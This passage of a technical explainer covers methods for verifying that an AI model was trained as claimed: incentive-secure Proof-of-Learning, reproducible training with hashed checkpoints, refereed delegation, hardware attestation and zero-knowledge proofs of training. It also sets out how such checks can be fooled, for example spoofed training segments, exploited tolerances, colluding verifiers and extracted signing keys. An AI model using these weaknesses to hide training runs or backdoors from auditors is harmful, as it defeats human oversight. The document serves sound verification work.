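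The error must therefore be so small that a cheater could not succeed in any realistic number of attempts. Cryptographers often aim for $2^{-128}$. To reach this with 100 invalid segments out of 10,000, the verifier would have to check about 5,850 segments instead of 300. If only one segment is invalid, the verifier cannot reach it without checking all 10,000. Even if the verifier checked 9,999, a cheater would need only about 10,000 attempts to find a sample that leaves out the invalid segment. Many full cryptographic proofs also derive their challenges from hashes, which has some pitfalls of its own.

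### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues accept that small cheats may pass, and try to ensure that nobody profits from them. They consider a blockchain that rewards people for training models instead of for solving Bitcoin's otherwise useless puzzles. They describe a trilemma in which perfect security, efficient verification and controllable difficulty are hard to combine. Repeating the whole run takes too much computation, and Proof-of-Learning's shortcut is open to attack. Rewarding accuracy makes checking easy, but nobody can predict how much work a given accuracy will require. Zhao and colleagues keep efficiency and controllable difficulty, and replace perfect security with a weaker property they call incentive security.

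Let $M$ be the cost of honest training, $R$ the reward and $\gamma R$ the fine for a prover who gets caught. A prover who trains a fraction $\rho$ of the stages honestly passes with probability $Q(\rho)$. If provers don't compete for the same job, the expected profit is

$$u(\rho) = Q(\rho)\,R - \big(1 - Q(\rho)\big)\,\gamma R - \rho M$$

The protocol is incentive-secure if $u(\rho) < u(1)$ for every $\rho < 1$, so that a prover does best by being completely honest. The full definition also allows for competition, where only the first prover to finish gets the reward.

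Making cheating unprofitable requires far fewer checks than an audit. Suppose a job costs $M$ to run and earns a reward of $2M$, with no fine for cheating. It has 10,000 stages, and a trusted verifier checks 10 of them at random. Skipping one stage saves $M/10{,}000$ but brings a 0.1% chance of losing the reward, an expected loss of $M/500$. That is twenty times the saving. With more stages and the same 10 checks, the saving and the risk from skipping one stage shrink in proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

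Zhao and colleagues prove that the required number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages. In this example, their formula gives 20 checks if competition is not too intense. Those 20 checks would catch a prover with 100 invalid stages only 18% of the time, but that is enough to make cheating unprofitable. With a fine comparable to the reward, the number of checks doesn't need to grow with the number of stages.

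The basic mechanism works as follows.

1. The task fixes the data, the learning rate and the method for setting the starting weights. A hash of the previous block and the prover's identity determines the order of the batches.
2. The prover trains in stages and publishes a hash of the weights after each one.
3. The verifier picks stages at random. The prover opens the weights before and after each, and the verifier repeats the stage and compares the result.
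4. The prover receives the reward if every check passes, and otherwise loses it and pays any fine.

The fixed settings rule out the near-zero learning rate used in the straight-line spoof, and a model trained earlier with another batch order won't fit the new task. The comparison requires an exact match, but hardware noise remains even when a shared seed fixes the batch order. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that machines may round differently and suggest high precision with a very low tolerance, so their guarantee still depends on how closely the verifier can repeat the computation.

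Verifiers also have an incentive to cheat. If the mechanism deters all dishonest provers, a verifier can save effort by approving everything without checking, which gives provers a reason to cheat again. Zhao and colleagues prove that no payment scheme makes honesty stable for both provers and verifiers if verifiers report only success or failure and checking costs anything.

The solution is to have the prover train a secret selection of stages with one of two alternative seeds and commit to which ones. These stages are still valid training, but they also serve as flags. Verifiers earn money for each flag they identify correctly, so they have to repeat the stages to get paid. Five verifiers check the same stages, and at least three must agree. A prover can disguise a false stage as a flag, which reduces $\kappa$ to one half, or to one eighth if two of the five verifiers collude with the prover.

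Zhao and colleagues tested this on two small image classifiers, each trained in 1,000 stages. When five verifiers each checked 50 stages, they detected almost all partly false records. Checking an honest record took each verifier 6.1% of the training time, or about 30% in total.

The guarantee assumes a rational prover who cares only about the reward and the cost of training. This is reasonable for delegated training, where a dishonest worker mainly wants to save computation. But a saboteur who plants a backdoor, or a developer who hides a forbidden run, may gain far more from one false segment than the computation it saves. If an auditor has a 3% chance of catching that segment, the penalty must be at least 32 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. Zhao and colleagues recognise this limitation and show that a malicious prover can get away with only a limited number of false stages.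 They leave the problem of limiting the damage from those stages to later work.

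## Can training be repeated exactly, so that hashes can be compared?

If a verifier tolerates small differences caused by hardware noise, a cheater can exploit that tolerance. If repeating honest training reproduced the logged weights exactly, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero and catch every false segment it repeated, including those in Fang and colleagues' straight-line spoof. Two parties could also check whether they have the same 140 GB checkpoint by comparing 32-byte hashes.

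Comparing hashes shows only whether two checkpoints are identical, so it can't be used to check whether they match within a tolerance. With ordinary training software, an honest prover and an honest verifier would usually get different hashes.

### Why the same sum gives different results

Training software stores weights as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits (about seven for the 32-bit kind). Most additions therefore end with a rounding, and the result of a long sum depends on the order of the terms. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic,

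$$(0.1 + (-0.1)) + 0.2 = 0.20000000298\ldots$$
$$(0.1 + 0.2) + (-0.1) = 0.20000001788\ldots$$

The first two numbers in the upper line cancel exactly, but in the lower line the machine has to round 0.1 + 0.2, and part of the rounding error remains after the subtraction. The results are neighbouring 32-bit numbers, but the difference carries into every later training step.

A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers at once by splitting the sum among many threads and combining their partial totals. Software splits the work differently on each type of processor because the types differ in core count and cache size. The order of addition can also change between two runs on the same chip. In an atomic addition, for instance, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that dividing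 a language model with 8 billion weights among four chips instead of two was enough on its own to change some of its predictions. It changed 18 times as many with a 4-bit number format as with a 16-bit one.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists some causes unrelated to order. Some chips compute $a \times b + c$ with one rounding and others with two. Apple's graphics processors replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Random number generators differ as well. Srivastava and colleagues found that five types of Nvidia processor produced identical random numbers from the same seed only when drawing up to 40,960 at a time. As the draws grew larger, one type after another began to deviate.

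Exact repetition is much easier on the same type of chip in the same arrangement. AI developers want it for finding bugs, but the slowdown it causes varies widely. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode for attention, a central operation in language models, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, and describes a schedule that makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a performance loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication for software that keeps the order of operations fixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek claims in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its deterministic software has minimal overhead. An auditor with an identical cluster could benefit directly from this work, but few auditors have one.

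### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues designed their method for a client who pays a trainer and later suspects cheating. An auditor repeats the whole training run, possibly on another type of processor. The trainer and auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the output of every layer to 32 bits, hoping this will remove the small differences between their chips' results.

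This usually works, but it fails when the two values lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Another of their examples shows the problem on a smaller scale, with 32-bit sums rounded to 16 bits. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 gives 23.3828144 in one order and 23.3828125 in another. The nearest 16-bit numbers are 23.375 and 23.390625, and the boundary between them is 23.3828125. The first sum rounds up and the second rounds down, which makes the difference between them about 8,000 times larger.

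The trainer therefore records which way it rounded.

1. For every number in a layer's output, the trainer logs "up", "down" or "ignore". It logs "ignore" when the 64-bit value was so close to the rounded one that another chip should reach the same result anyway.
2. The auditor repeats the training. Where the log contradicts the auditor's own rounding, the auditor follows the log.
3. Both hash their checkpoints into Merkle trees and compare the roots. If the roots match, the audit is over.
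4. If not, they compare the two branches below the root, follow the earliest one that differs and continue downwards. With a million checkpoints, about 20 rounds lead to the first checkpoint on which they disagree.
5. A judge can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, on which both parties agree.

They tested this on full training of ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning of GPT-2, with 117 million. For every pairing of three types of Nvidia processor (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), the auditor reproduced the trainer's weights exactly. Training with this method took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the baseline, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. Their table describes the baseline only as training without rounding or disk writes, so these ratios may leave out the extra time taken by 64-bit arithmetic.

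Storage is the main limitation. After compression, the log took about 96 MB per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. At that rate, the 100 epochs of ResNet-50 training would produce about 7.5 TB. Srivastava and colleagues say that Proof-of-Learning would need over 140 times as much storage for GPT-2, but that figure assumes 2.78 GB per checkpoint. A checkpoint containing only the weights, at four bytes each, would take 468 MB, which reduces the advantage to about 25 times. For ResNet-50, a weights-only checkpoint takes about 92 MB, so the log saves no storage.

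In an average ResNet-50 step, the auditor needed only about 25 of the log's roughly 456 million entries, but the trainer cannot tell in advance which ones the auditor will need. Rounding away five more bits made all corrections unnecessary in the tests, although this is not guaranteed for other networks.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the auditor's calculation. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could only choose among slightly different models, all trained on the right data, because few values fall close enough to a boundary. But as they define the correction, the auditor follows the log whenever it disagrees with the auditor's own value, even if that value is far from the boundary. An auditor should therefore also check that the value is close to the boundary before correcting it.

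### Two trainers and a referee

The client may have no powerful auditor. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older cryptographic idea called refereed delegation. The client gives the same job to two or more trainers and accepts the result if their hashes match. If the hashes differ, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, finds out who is wrong.

The referee begins by looking for the first training step on which the trainers disagree. Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and each trainer has kept 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. The trainers send the hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs. The trainers rerun the 400 steps before it and hash every 20th, then rerun the 20 steps before the first mismatch among those hashes and hash each one. This isolates a single step after each trainer has repeated only 420 steps,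 about 5% of the run. Keeping 100 checkpoints would reduce this to about 1% but take more storage.

A single step of a large model is still too much work for the referee, so the search continues within it. The step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a known order. The trainers hash a description of each operation along with its inputs and outputs. A checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over these hashes, so neither trainer can now change its account of the step.

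The referee finds the first record that differs. If the trainers describe the operation differently, the referee checks the client's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee uses a Merkle proof or an earlier record they agreed on to determine who is right. The referee has to recompute the operation only if they disagree about the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split a large operation into smaller ones and continue the search.

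The protocol assumes that honest trainers get identical results on different hardware. Gensyn, the company behind it, wrote a library called RepOps to make the results identical. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps computes different entries in parallel but adds the terms of each entry one after another, in a fixed order. This leaves part of the processor idle, especially when the matrices are small.

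The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the chip. On an Nvidia A100, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 1.67 times as long as with standard software. On the older T4, it took 4.7 times as long. DistilBERT, a smaller language model, took about four times as long on the A100. These tests used a single processor and 32-bit numbers, while large developers train on many processors and mostly use shorter number formats.

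### A full training run that anyone can repeat

In 2026, Gensyn used a newer version of RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Training covered 400 billion tokens and took about 28 days on 48 Nvidia H100 processors. Gensyn hashed the complete training state after each of the 80,957 steps. Donaghy and colleagues also fixed the order of the data and the order in which the processors combine their gradients. An auditor can therefore repeat any step on a single device, whether an Nvidia or Apple graphics processor or an ordinary CPU.

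Without hashing, a step took 5.2 times as long as it would have with standard software on all six machines of the cluster, and 6.8 times as long on one machine. Hashing added about 6 seconds, bringing the typical step to 28 seconds, or about 6.7 times as long as with standard software on the full cluster. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing time by doing that work on the graphics processors.

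They reached this speed partly by using 8-bit whole numbers for most matrix multiplications. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the number format. With 16-bit floating-point numbers, RepOps was about 12 times slower than standard software on one machine. However, the model trained with 8-bit numbers learned somewhat less well than a 16-bit version with the same design and data.

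Checking the published hashes still requires someone to repeat the training steps. If one H100 runs at an eighth of the speed of the eight-processor machine, a typical step would take about 15 minutes and the whole run about 2.4 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check individual steps. If the volunteers picked steps at random, they would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover all of them, so someone should assign the steps. The released checkpoints are 100 steps apart. To check a step between two of them, a volunteer must either repeat the steps since the last checkpoint or get the state from someone else and check its hash against the published one. Since RepOps is proprietary, the volunteers depend on Gensyn's software.

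### Making the order irrelevant

Fixing the order doesn't always produce identical results on chips from different manufacturers, because their fast matrix circuits may round intermediate results differently. Rhyner and colleagues avoid this problem by adding without any intermediate rounding. Their system is for training with 4-bit numbers in which each block of 32 shares a scale, always a power of two. The products in a sum are then whole multiples of some small common unit. If $t_i$ is the number of units in product $i$, and

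$$\sum_i |t_i| < 2^{24}$$

then every partial total fits exactly into a 32-bit floating-point number, provided that the unit is neither too large nor too small for the format. Nothing gets rounded, so every order gives the same result.

In their measurements, 99.2% of matrix results could have been computed this way. Their software uses a quick estimate to identify results that certainly meet the condition. It recomputes the others exactly, and uses exact arithmetic from the start for operations where the estimate rarely succeeds. An AMD and an Nvidia processor type produced identical training states over 200 training steps of the model with 8 billion weights. The slowdown was 12% to 61% with larger inputs and reached 77% with smaller ones.

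The slowdowns in the table have different baselines, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Where results matched exactly | Baseline | Time relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of Nvidia processor, using the trainer's log | Same training without rounding or disk writes | Trainer 1.2–1.4, auditor 1.3–1.7 |
| Arun and colleagues, Llama with 1 billion weights | Single processors of different types | Standard 32-bit software | 1.67 on an A100, 4.7 on a T4 |
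| Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia and Apple graphics processors, CPUs | Standard 16-bit software | 5.2–6.8, without hashing |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia, different divisions of the work | The same 4-bit training without exact sums | 1.12–1.77 |

The result from Rhyner and colleagues is the most promising for large models, but it covers only a short run and one number format. Open-1B is much stronger evidence that a complete training run can be made repeatable, though it involves trade-offs that a developer of a leading model would be unlikely to accept voluntarily.

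### One honest trainer

Refereed delegation guarantees that the referee accepts the correct output, as long as at least one trainer is honest and honest trainers always get identical results. All the other trainers can be dishonest, so the guarantee is much stronger than that of a majority vote. It also covers every step, including the single false jump that a random sample would probably miss.

If all the trainers are dishonest and submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they submit different false results, the referee accepts one of them. Arun and colleagues note that trainers might collude or suffer the same fault because they rent machines in the same data centre. A client can reduce this risk by choosing trainers with different owners and equipment, but can't calculate the remaining risk.

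Repeating the training also requires much more computation. With two trainers and a slowdown of 1.67, it takes 3.3 times the computation of ordinary training. With a slowdown of 5.2, it takes more than ten times as much. Calling an auditor only when something looks wrong avoids most of this extra computation, but then nobody repeats the runs that arouse no suspicion.

The other trainer or auditor needs the training data, the code and the starting weights, and the referee in Verde also has access to the data. Sharing these is fine for an open model such as Open-1B, but a company that wants to keep its data secret would have to trust a competitor or an outside auditor with it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works for closed models only if the trainer is willing to show the auditor the weights.

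Xia and colleagues point out that someone who arrives later can't confirm the result without repeating the training, whereas anyone can check a cryptographic proof. Anyone who doesn't repeat the training has to trust that one of the original trainers was honest.

*TAO* (2025) describes a related protocol that runs on ordinary floating-point hardware and avoids the slowdown by keeping a separate tolerance for each operation. A dispute still ends at a single operation, but if the mathematical limit on that operation's rounding error is too loose to settle the dispute, a committee has to vote.

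### Attestation by trusted hardware

Trusted hardware allows training to be verified without repeating it or disclosing the data. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the program it loads there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the training program adds hashes of its dataset, settings and final weights, the attestation certifies that this program, run on this data, produced these weights.

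Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature without seeing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that a trusted computer can also certify which source its data came from, but cannot ensure the source is correct.

The protection can add very little running time. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid, who both work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on one machine with the protection on and off. Throughput for language-model inference fell by only 1–3% with well-configured software, and by 30–40% with the usual settings. These percentages don't carry over directly to training, because part of the overhead grows with the encrypted traffic between graphics processors, and large training runs exchange gradients at every step.

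The signature is only as reliable as the chip and its maker. A flaw in the protected environment could let other software interfere with the training while the attestation still looks valid. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor, because whoever has the key can sign false statements. As with Shavit's firmware logging, a developer who owns the processors may break their protection, and a manufacturer may collude, here by issuing a valid key to a false device. An inspector could not tell from the signature that this had happened.

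## How does a zero-knowledge proof of training work?

A client who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof of training removes the need for this trust, and the client can check it without repeating the training. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined this kind of proof, abbreviated zkPoT. The prover publishes a commitment $c_D$ to a dataset and a commitment $c_M$ to a model. It then proves that it has a dataset $D$ matching $c_D$ and a model $M$ matching $c_M$, and that running a specified training algorithm $L$ on $D$ produces $M$.

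The verifier receives the proof, the two commitments and a description of $L$, including the architecture, the number of steps, the batch size and the learning rate. The data and weights stay secret. The prover can later use the same commitments to prove other claims, such as that $M$ produced a certain answer or that $D$ contains a certain example.

Jia and colleagues wanted forging a Proof-of-Learning to take at least as much computation as training. Under Garg and colleagues' definition, a cheater with any realistic amount of computing power should fail to prove a false claim, even if they use far more computation than training takes.

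A single wrong step makes the claim false, so a sound proof has to cover every step. Checking a random sample of segments will usually miss a single false one. The verifier of a zkPoT reads only a tiny part of the computation, but it will almost certainly catch a single wrong multiplication because the prover encodes its lists of numbers as polynomials. Two lists that differ in one entry give polynomials that differ almost everywhere, so a check at one random point will almost certainly reveal the difference.

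### Turning weights into integers

Proof systems calculate with the integers from 0 to $q-1$, where $q$ is a large prime and results wrap around at $q$, much as hours do on a clock. The prover therefore has to convert its real numbers. With $m$ binary digits after the point, a number $a$ becomes

$$\mathrm{Rep}(a) = a \cdot 2^m \bmod q$$

With $m = 16$, 0.5 becomes 32,768 and 0.25 becomes 16,384. A negative number such as −0.5 becomes $q - 32{,}768$, and integers above $q/2$ represent negative numbers. Addition works directly on these integers. Multiplication applies the scale twice, so the prover must divide the product by $2^{16}$. For example, 32,768 × 16,384 is $2^{29}$, and dividing by $2^{16}$ gives 8,192, the integer for 0.125. This division generally leaves a remainder, so every product needs a rounding step, which the proof must also cover.

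Since the order of addition doesn't affect a sum of integers, hardware noise disappears and the verifier needs no tolerance $\delta$. But the proof then covers training with these integers, so it can't certify a run the developer has already done with ordinary floating-point numbers. Garg and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, and say such changes are standard in privacy-preserving machine learning and barely affect accuracy. Some researchers want to avoid the conversion. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026), for example, studies interactive proofs for approximate calculations.

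### Writing a training step as equations

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the equations for a fully connected network. Let $A^{(0)}$ be a batch of examples, one per row, $Y$ the correct answers, and $W^{(\ell)}$ the weights of layer $\ell$, out of $L$ layers. One training step consists of four parts.

1. In the forward pass, each layer computes $Z^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell-1)} W^{(\ell)}$. All but the last then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to get $A^{(\ell)}$.
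2. The error at the output is $G_Z^{(L)} = Z^{(L)} - Y$, if the loss is the squared difference.
3. The backward pass carries this error towards the input. For each earlier layer it computes $G_A^{(\ell)} = G_Z^{(\ell+1)} W^{(\ell+1)\top}$, then sets the entries to zero wherever ReLU did so in the forward pass, which gives $G_Z^{(\ell)}$. The gradient for the weights is $G_W^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell-1)\top} G_Z^{(\ell)}$.
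4. The update subtracts $\eta\, G_W^{(\ell)}$ from $W^{(\ell)}$.

The largest network that Sun and colleagues tested has eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and about 10.5 million weights. With 64 images per batch, one training step takes about 1.8 billion multiplications. But these multiplications make up 26 matrix products, and a verifier can check each matrix product as a whole.

The batch, the old and new weights, and all the intermediate matrices form the witness, the private values the prover needs to make the proof.

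### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Suppose the prover claims that $AB = C$, working modulo 101, with

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The verifier picks a random vector, say $r = (2, 3)$, and checks whether $A(Br) = Cr$. Here $Br = (28, 38)$, so $A(Br) = (104, 236)$, which is $(3, 34)$ modulo 101. The product $Cr$ is also $(104, 236)$, so the check passes.

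If the prover had written 51 in place of 50, the second entry of $Cr$ would have been 239, or 37 modulo 101. This doesn't match 34, so the verifier would have rejected the product. The false entry would have passed only if the second number in $r$ had been zero, which has a probability of 1 in 101. For any false product, the probability of passing is at most one divided by the prime. Proof systems can use primes of around $2^{255}$, which makes this probability negligible.

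Computer scientists call this test Freivalds' algorithm. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 1.07 billion multiplications, whereas the test takes about 3.1 million.

The verifier must choose $r$ after the prover has fixed $C$. A prover who knew that $r$ would be $(2, 3)$ could change the second row of $C$ from $(43, 50)$ to $(46, 48)$. The added 3 × 2 and the subtracted 2 × 3 cancel, so the false product would pass the check. Random checks of training segments rely on the same commit-then-challenge order.

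Freivalds' algorithm alone isn't enough for a zkPoT because the verifier has to read all three matrices, which contain the secret weights and data. To avoid this, the prover commits to the matrices and answers questions about the committed values.

### Polynomial commitments

To commit to a list of numbers as a polynomial, the prover first labels the entries with binary digits. Take the list 3, 5, 2, 7, with the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11. Exactly one polynomial takes these four values at the four labels without any variable having a power above one:

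$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3 - x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_1x_2$$

For example, $f(1,1) = 3 - 1 + 2 + 3 = 7$. The polynomial $f$ is the multilinear extension of the list, and a list of a million entries needs only 20 variables. At a point that isn't a label, such as $(20, 7)$, the polynomial's value is a weighted sum of all the entries, with weights that anyone can compute from the point.

A polynomial commitment is a short value that fixes a polynomial encoding a list of numbers. The verifier can later ask for the polynomial's value at any point, and the prover returns it with a short proof that it is correct. The value at a random point depends on every entry in the list, whereas opening one entry in a Merkle tree gives no information about the others.

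Sun and colleagues build theirs from Pedersen commitments. For a list $S_0, \ldots, S_{d-1}$, the basic version is

$$c = h^{r}\, g_0^{S_0}\, g_1^{S_1} \cdots g_{d-1}^{S_{d-1}}$$

Here $h$ and the $g_i$ are public points on an elliptic curve, where "multiplying" two points gives a third. The random number $r$ hides the list. To open $c$ to a different list, a cheater would have to find which power of one public point gives another, which nobody knows a practical way to do. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two lists, so a verifier with commitments to the old weights and to the rounded update can compute a commitment to the new weights without seeing the weights or the update.

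Garg and colleagues use a scheme based only on hashes, which avoids the slow operations on curve points.

### The sumcheck protocol

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, so the prover must prove that a long sum is correct. In the sumcheck protocol, the prover and verifier remove one variable per round, until the verifier only has to check the value of a polynomial at a single point.

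For example, the prover might commit to the polynomial $f$ above and claim that its values at the four labels add up to 17, again modulo 101.

1. The prover sends the partial sum over $x_2$, as a polynomial in $x_1$. This is $f(x_1, 0) + f(x_1, 1) = 8 + x_1$. The verifier sets $x_1$ to 0 and to 1, and checks that 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random number for $x_1$, say 20. The claim is now that $f(20, 0) + f(20, 1) = 28$.
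3. The prover sends $f(20, x_2) = 84 + 62x_2$. The verifier checks that 84 + 146 = 230, which is 28 modulo 101.
4. The verifier picks a random number for $x_2$, say 7. The claim is now that $f(20, 7) = 84 + 434 = 518$, which is 13 modulo 101.
5. The prover opens the polynomial commitment at $(20, 7)$. The value is 13, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a false sum of 18. The honest polynomial $8 + x_1$ would fail the first check, since 8 + 9 is 17, so the prover has to send another, such as $8 + 2x_1$, which gives 8 + 10 = 18. The verifier again picks 20, and the prover must defend a value of 48, when the true value is 28. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point (here at $x_1 = 0$), so only one of the verifier's 101 possible choices would have turned the false claim into a true one.

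In the next round, the prover needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 48 modulo 101, and sends $84 + 82x_2$. The verifier picks 7, which gives 658, or 52 modulo 101. When the prover opens the commitment, the value at $(20, 7)$ is 13, not 52, so the verifier rejects. The prover had two chances to avoid detection, each with a probability of 1 in 101, or about 2% in total. With a prime of around $2^{255}$, the chance is practically zero even after many rounds.

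A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The verifier does a little arithmetic in each round. The prover has to go through all the terms in the first round, but the number of terms halves with each round after that.

For a matrix product $Z = XY$, the verifier picks a random row position $u$ and a random column position $v$, which needn't be ordinary whole rows or columns, and the two parties run a sumcheck on

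$$\widetilde{Z}(u, v) = \sum_j \widetilde{X}(u, j)\, \widetilde{Y}(j, v)$$

where the tilde marks the multilinear extension. If $X$ has 1,024 columns, this takes ten rounds. The prover's messages are now quadratic polynomials, because each term multiplies two others, and two different quadratics can meet at two points instead of one. At the end, the verifier needs just one value from each of the three matrices.

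The prover can open commitments to these values or prove them with another sumcheck. Chaining sumchecks lets the prover work back from the output through a series of calculations without committing to every matrix in between. This chained version is called the GKR protocol, after its inventors Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

The messages in a sumcheck leak a little information about the private values. Zero-knowledge versions of the protocol use random masks to hide this information. Sun and colleagues note that these versions add very little computation when the sums have many terms.

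In both worked examples, a live verifier picks the random numbers. To make a proof that anyone can check later, the prover can instead derive them from a hash of everything it has sent so far. A cheater can then retry, as with hash-derived samples of training segments, but the prime is so large that even many retries are very unlikely to succeed. Mistakes in how the numbers are derived can still make the proof unsound.

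### ReLU, rounding and softmax

Polynomials can't easily express ReLU, because it depends on whether a number is negative, and integers that wrap around have no natural sign. The prover therefore also commits to the binary digits of each number. With four digits, the last of which counts as −8, the number −3 is

$$1 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 4 - 1 \cdot 8 = -3$$

The last digit $b$ is 1 for negative numbers and 0 otherwise, so ReLU becomes ordinary arithmetic, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (1-b)\,z$. The prover must show that the digits represent $z$ and that each is really 0 or 1. It shows the latter by proving that $d(d-1) = 0$ for every digit $d$. A false digit of 2 would give 2 instead of 0.

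The same digits serve as a range check, since a number that fits into four of them must lie between −8 and 7. Rounding needs this check. When the prover divides $Z$ by $2^{16}$, it supplies a rounded result $Z'$ and a remainder $R$ with

$$Z = 2^{16} Z' + R$$

Without a limit on $R$, a cheater could pick any $Z'$ and put the difference into the remainder. The range check requires $R$ to be between $-2^{15}$ and $2^{15}-1$, which leaves only one possible $Z'$.

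The backward pass uses the same sign digits as the forward pass, because the gradient is zero wherever ReLU output zero. In the network with eight hidden layers, each step with 64 pictures produces about 524,000 ReLU inputs and as many gradients. At 48 digits each, the prover commits to roughly 50 million digits per step. One sumcheck can verify that $b(b-1) = 0$ for every digit $b$.

This works only while the numbers stay between −32,768 and just under 32,768, the range Sun and colleagues allow. If training produces a number outside that range, even an honest prover can't make a valid proof. Sun and colleagues saw no overflow in their experiments.

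Softmax, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, requires exponentials. Binary digits don't help much there, but a lookup table does. As Xia and colleagues explain, the two parties agree in advance on a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. One common method first merges each pair into a single number with a random coefficient. If the prover used the values $a_i$, the table contains the values $t_j$, and the prover claims to have used $t_j$ exactly $m_j$ times, the verifier picks a random $x$ and the prover shows that

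$$\sum_i \frac{1}{x - a_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{x - t_j}$$

If some $a_i$ is missing from the table, no term on the right can match its term on the left, so the two sides differ for almost every $x$. Both sides are long sums, so a prover can use sumcheck to prove their values.

The table must not get too large. Inputs of 16 binary digits need 65,536 rows, but inputs of 32 digits would need 4.3 billion. Since $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, the prover can split a 32-digit input into two halves, look up each in a table of 65,536 rows and multiply the results. Softmax then divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, and the prover can handle this division like the rounding above, with a quotient, a remainder and a range check.

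### Linking the steps

Each proof covers one training step. To connect consecutive steps, the verifier checks that the commitment to the new weights from one step is also the commitment to the old weights in the next. If all these commitments match, the proofs cover the run from the starting weights to the final ones. But a run of 78,000 steps, like ResNet-20's, would need 78,000 proofs, and the verifier would have to check them all.

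Sun and colleagues shorten this by stacking. Every step contains the same kinds of matrix products, so the prover can stack the matrices from many steps and layers and prove all the products of one kind together. Since the prover has committed to the numbers on both sides of every ReLU, the order of the steps no longer matters. For a stack of products numbered by $n$, the equation becomes

$$\widetilde{Z}(w, u, v) = \sum_n \beta(w, n) \sum_j \widetilde{X}(n, u, j)\, \widetilde{Y}(n, j, v)$$

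where $w$ is another random point and $\beta(w, n)$ gives each product its own weight. An error in one product changes the total for almost every $w$. Stacking 1,024 products adds only ten rounds to the sumcheck. The prover has to keep the values from all the stacked steps until it makes the proof, however, so for a long run it has to divide the steps into groups, and the total size still grows with the number of groups.

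Recursion removes this growth. Checking a proof is itself a fairly short calculation, so a prover can prove that it did the check correctly. The proof for step 2 shows that step 2 is correct and that the prover has checked a valid proof for step 1. Each later proof does the same for its own step and the proof before it. The verifier checks only the last proof, which covers the entire run and is no larger than the others. The prover doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop training, but proving the check adds work at every step.

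### From logistic regression to deep networks

Garg and colleagues built their system for logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights and predicts one of two outcomes. They considered two existing methods unsuitable on their own. Short general-purpose proofs took at least a thousand times as long to make as the training itself. An earlier attempt to use such a proof for linear regression, an even simpler model, ran out of memory at around 2,000 examples on a machine with 64 GB. That proof would have shown only that the final model fitted the data well, not how it was trained.

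The alternative was "MPC-in-the-head", in which the prover splits its data into random shares and simulates a group of parties on its own computer, each of which calculates with one share. The prover commits to a record of everything each party sees. The verifier then picks some of the parties at random, and the prover opens their records. The opened records don't reveal the data, but they would probably contain a contradiction if the prover had cheated. The method handles rounding well, but the proof becomes about as large as the calculation.

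Garg and colleagues therefore used simulated parties for the rounding and short proofs for the multiplications. They also replaced the smooth curve of logistic regression with three straight pieces. On a 4 GB dataset with 262,144 records, the prover needed about 70 minutes, while ordinary training took about one second. Most of the 70 minutes went to checks on the data, which the prover can reuse when it trains another model on the same records. The total excludes a preparatory phase, which they did not time. The proof was practical for a small model, but *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) points out that it does not address the scale and structure of deep networks.

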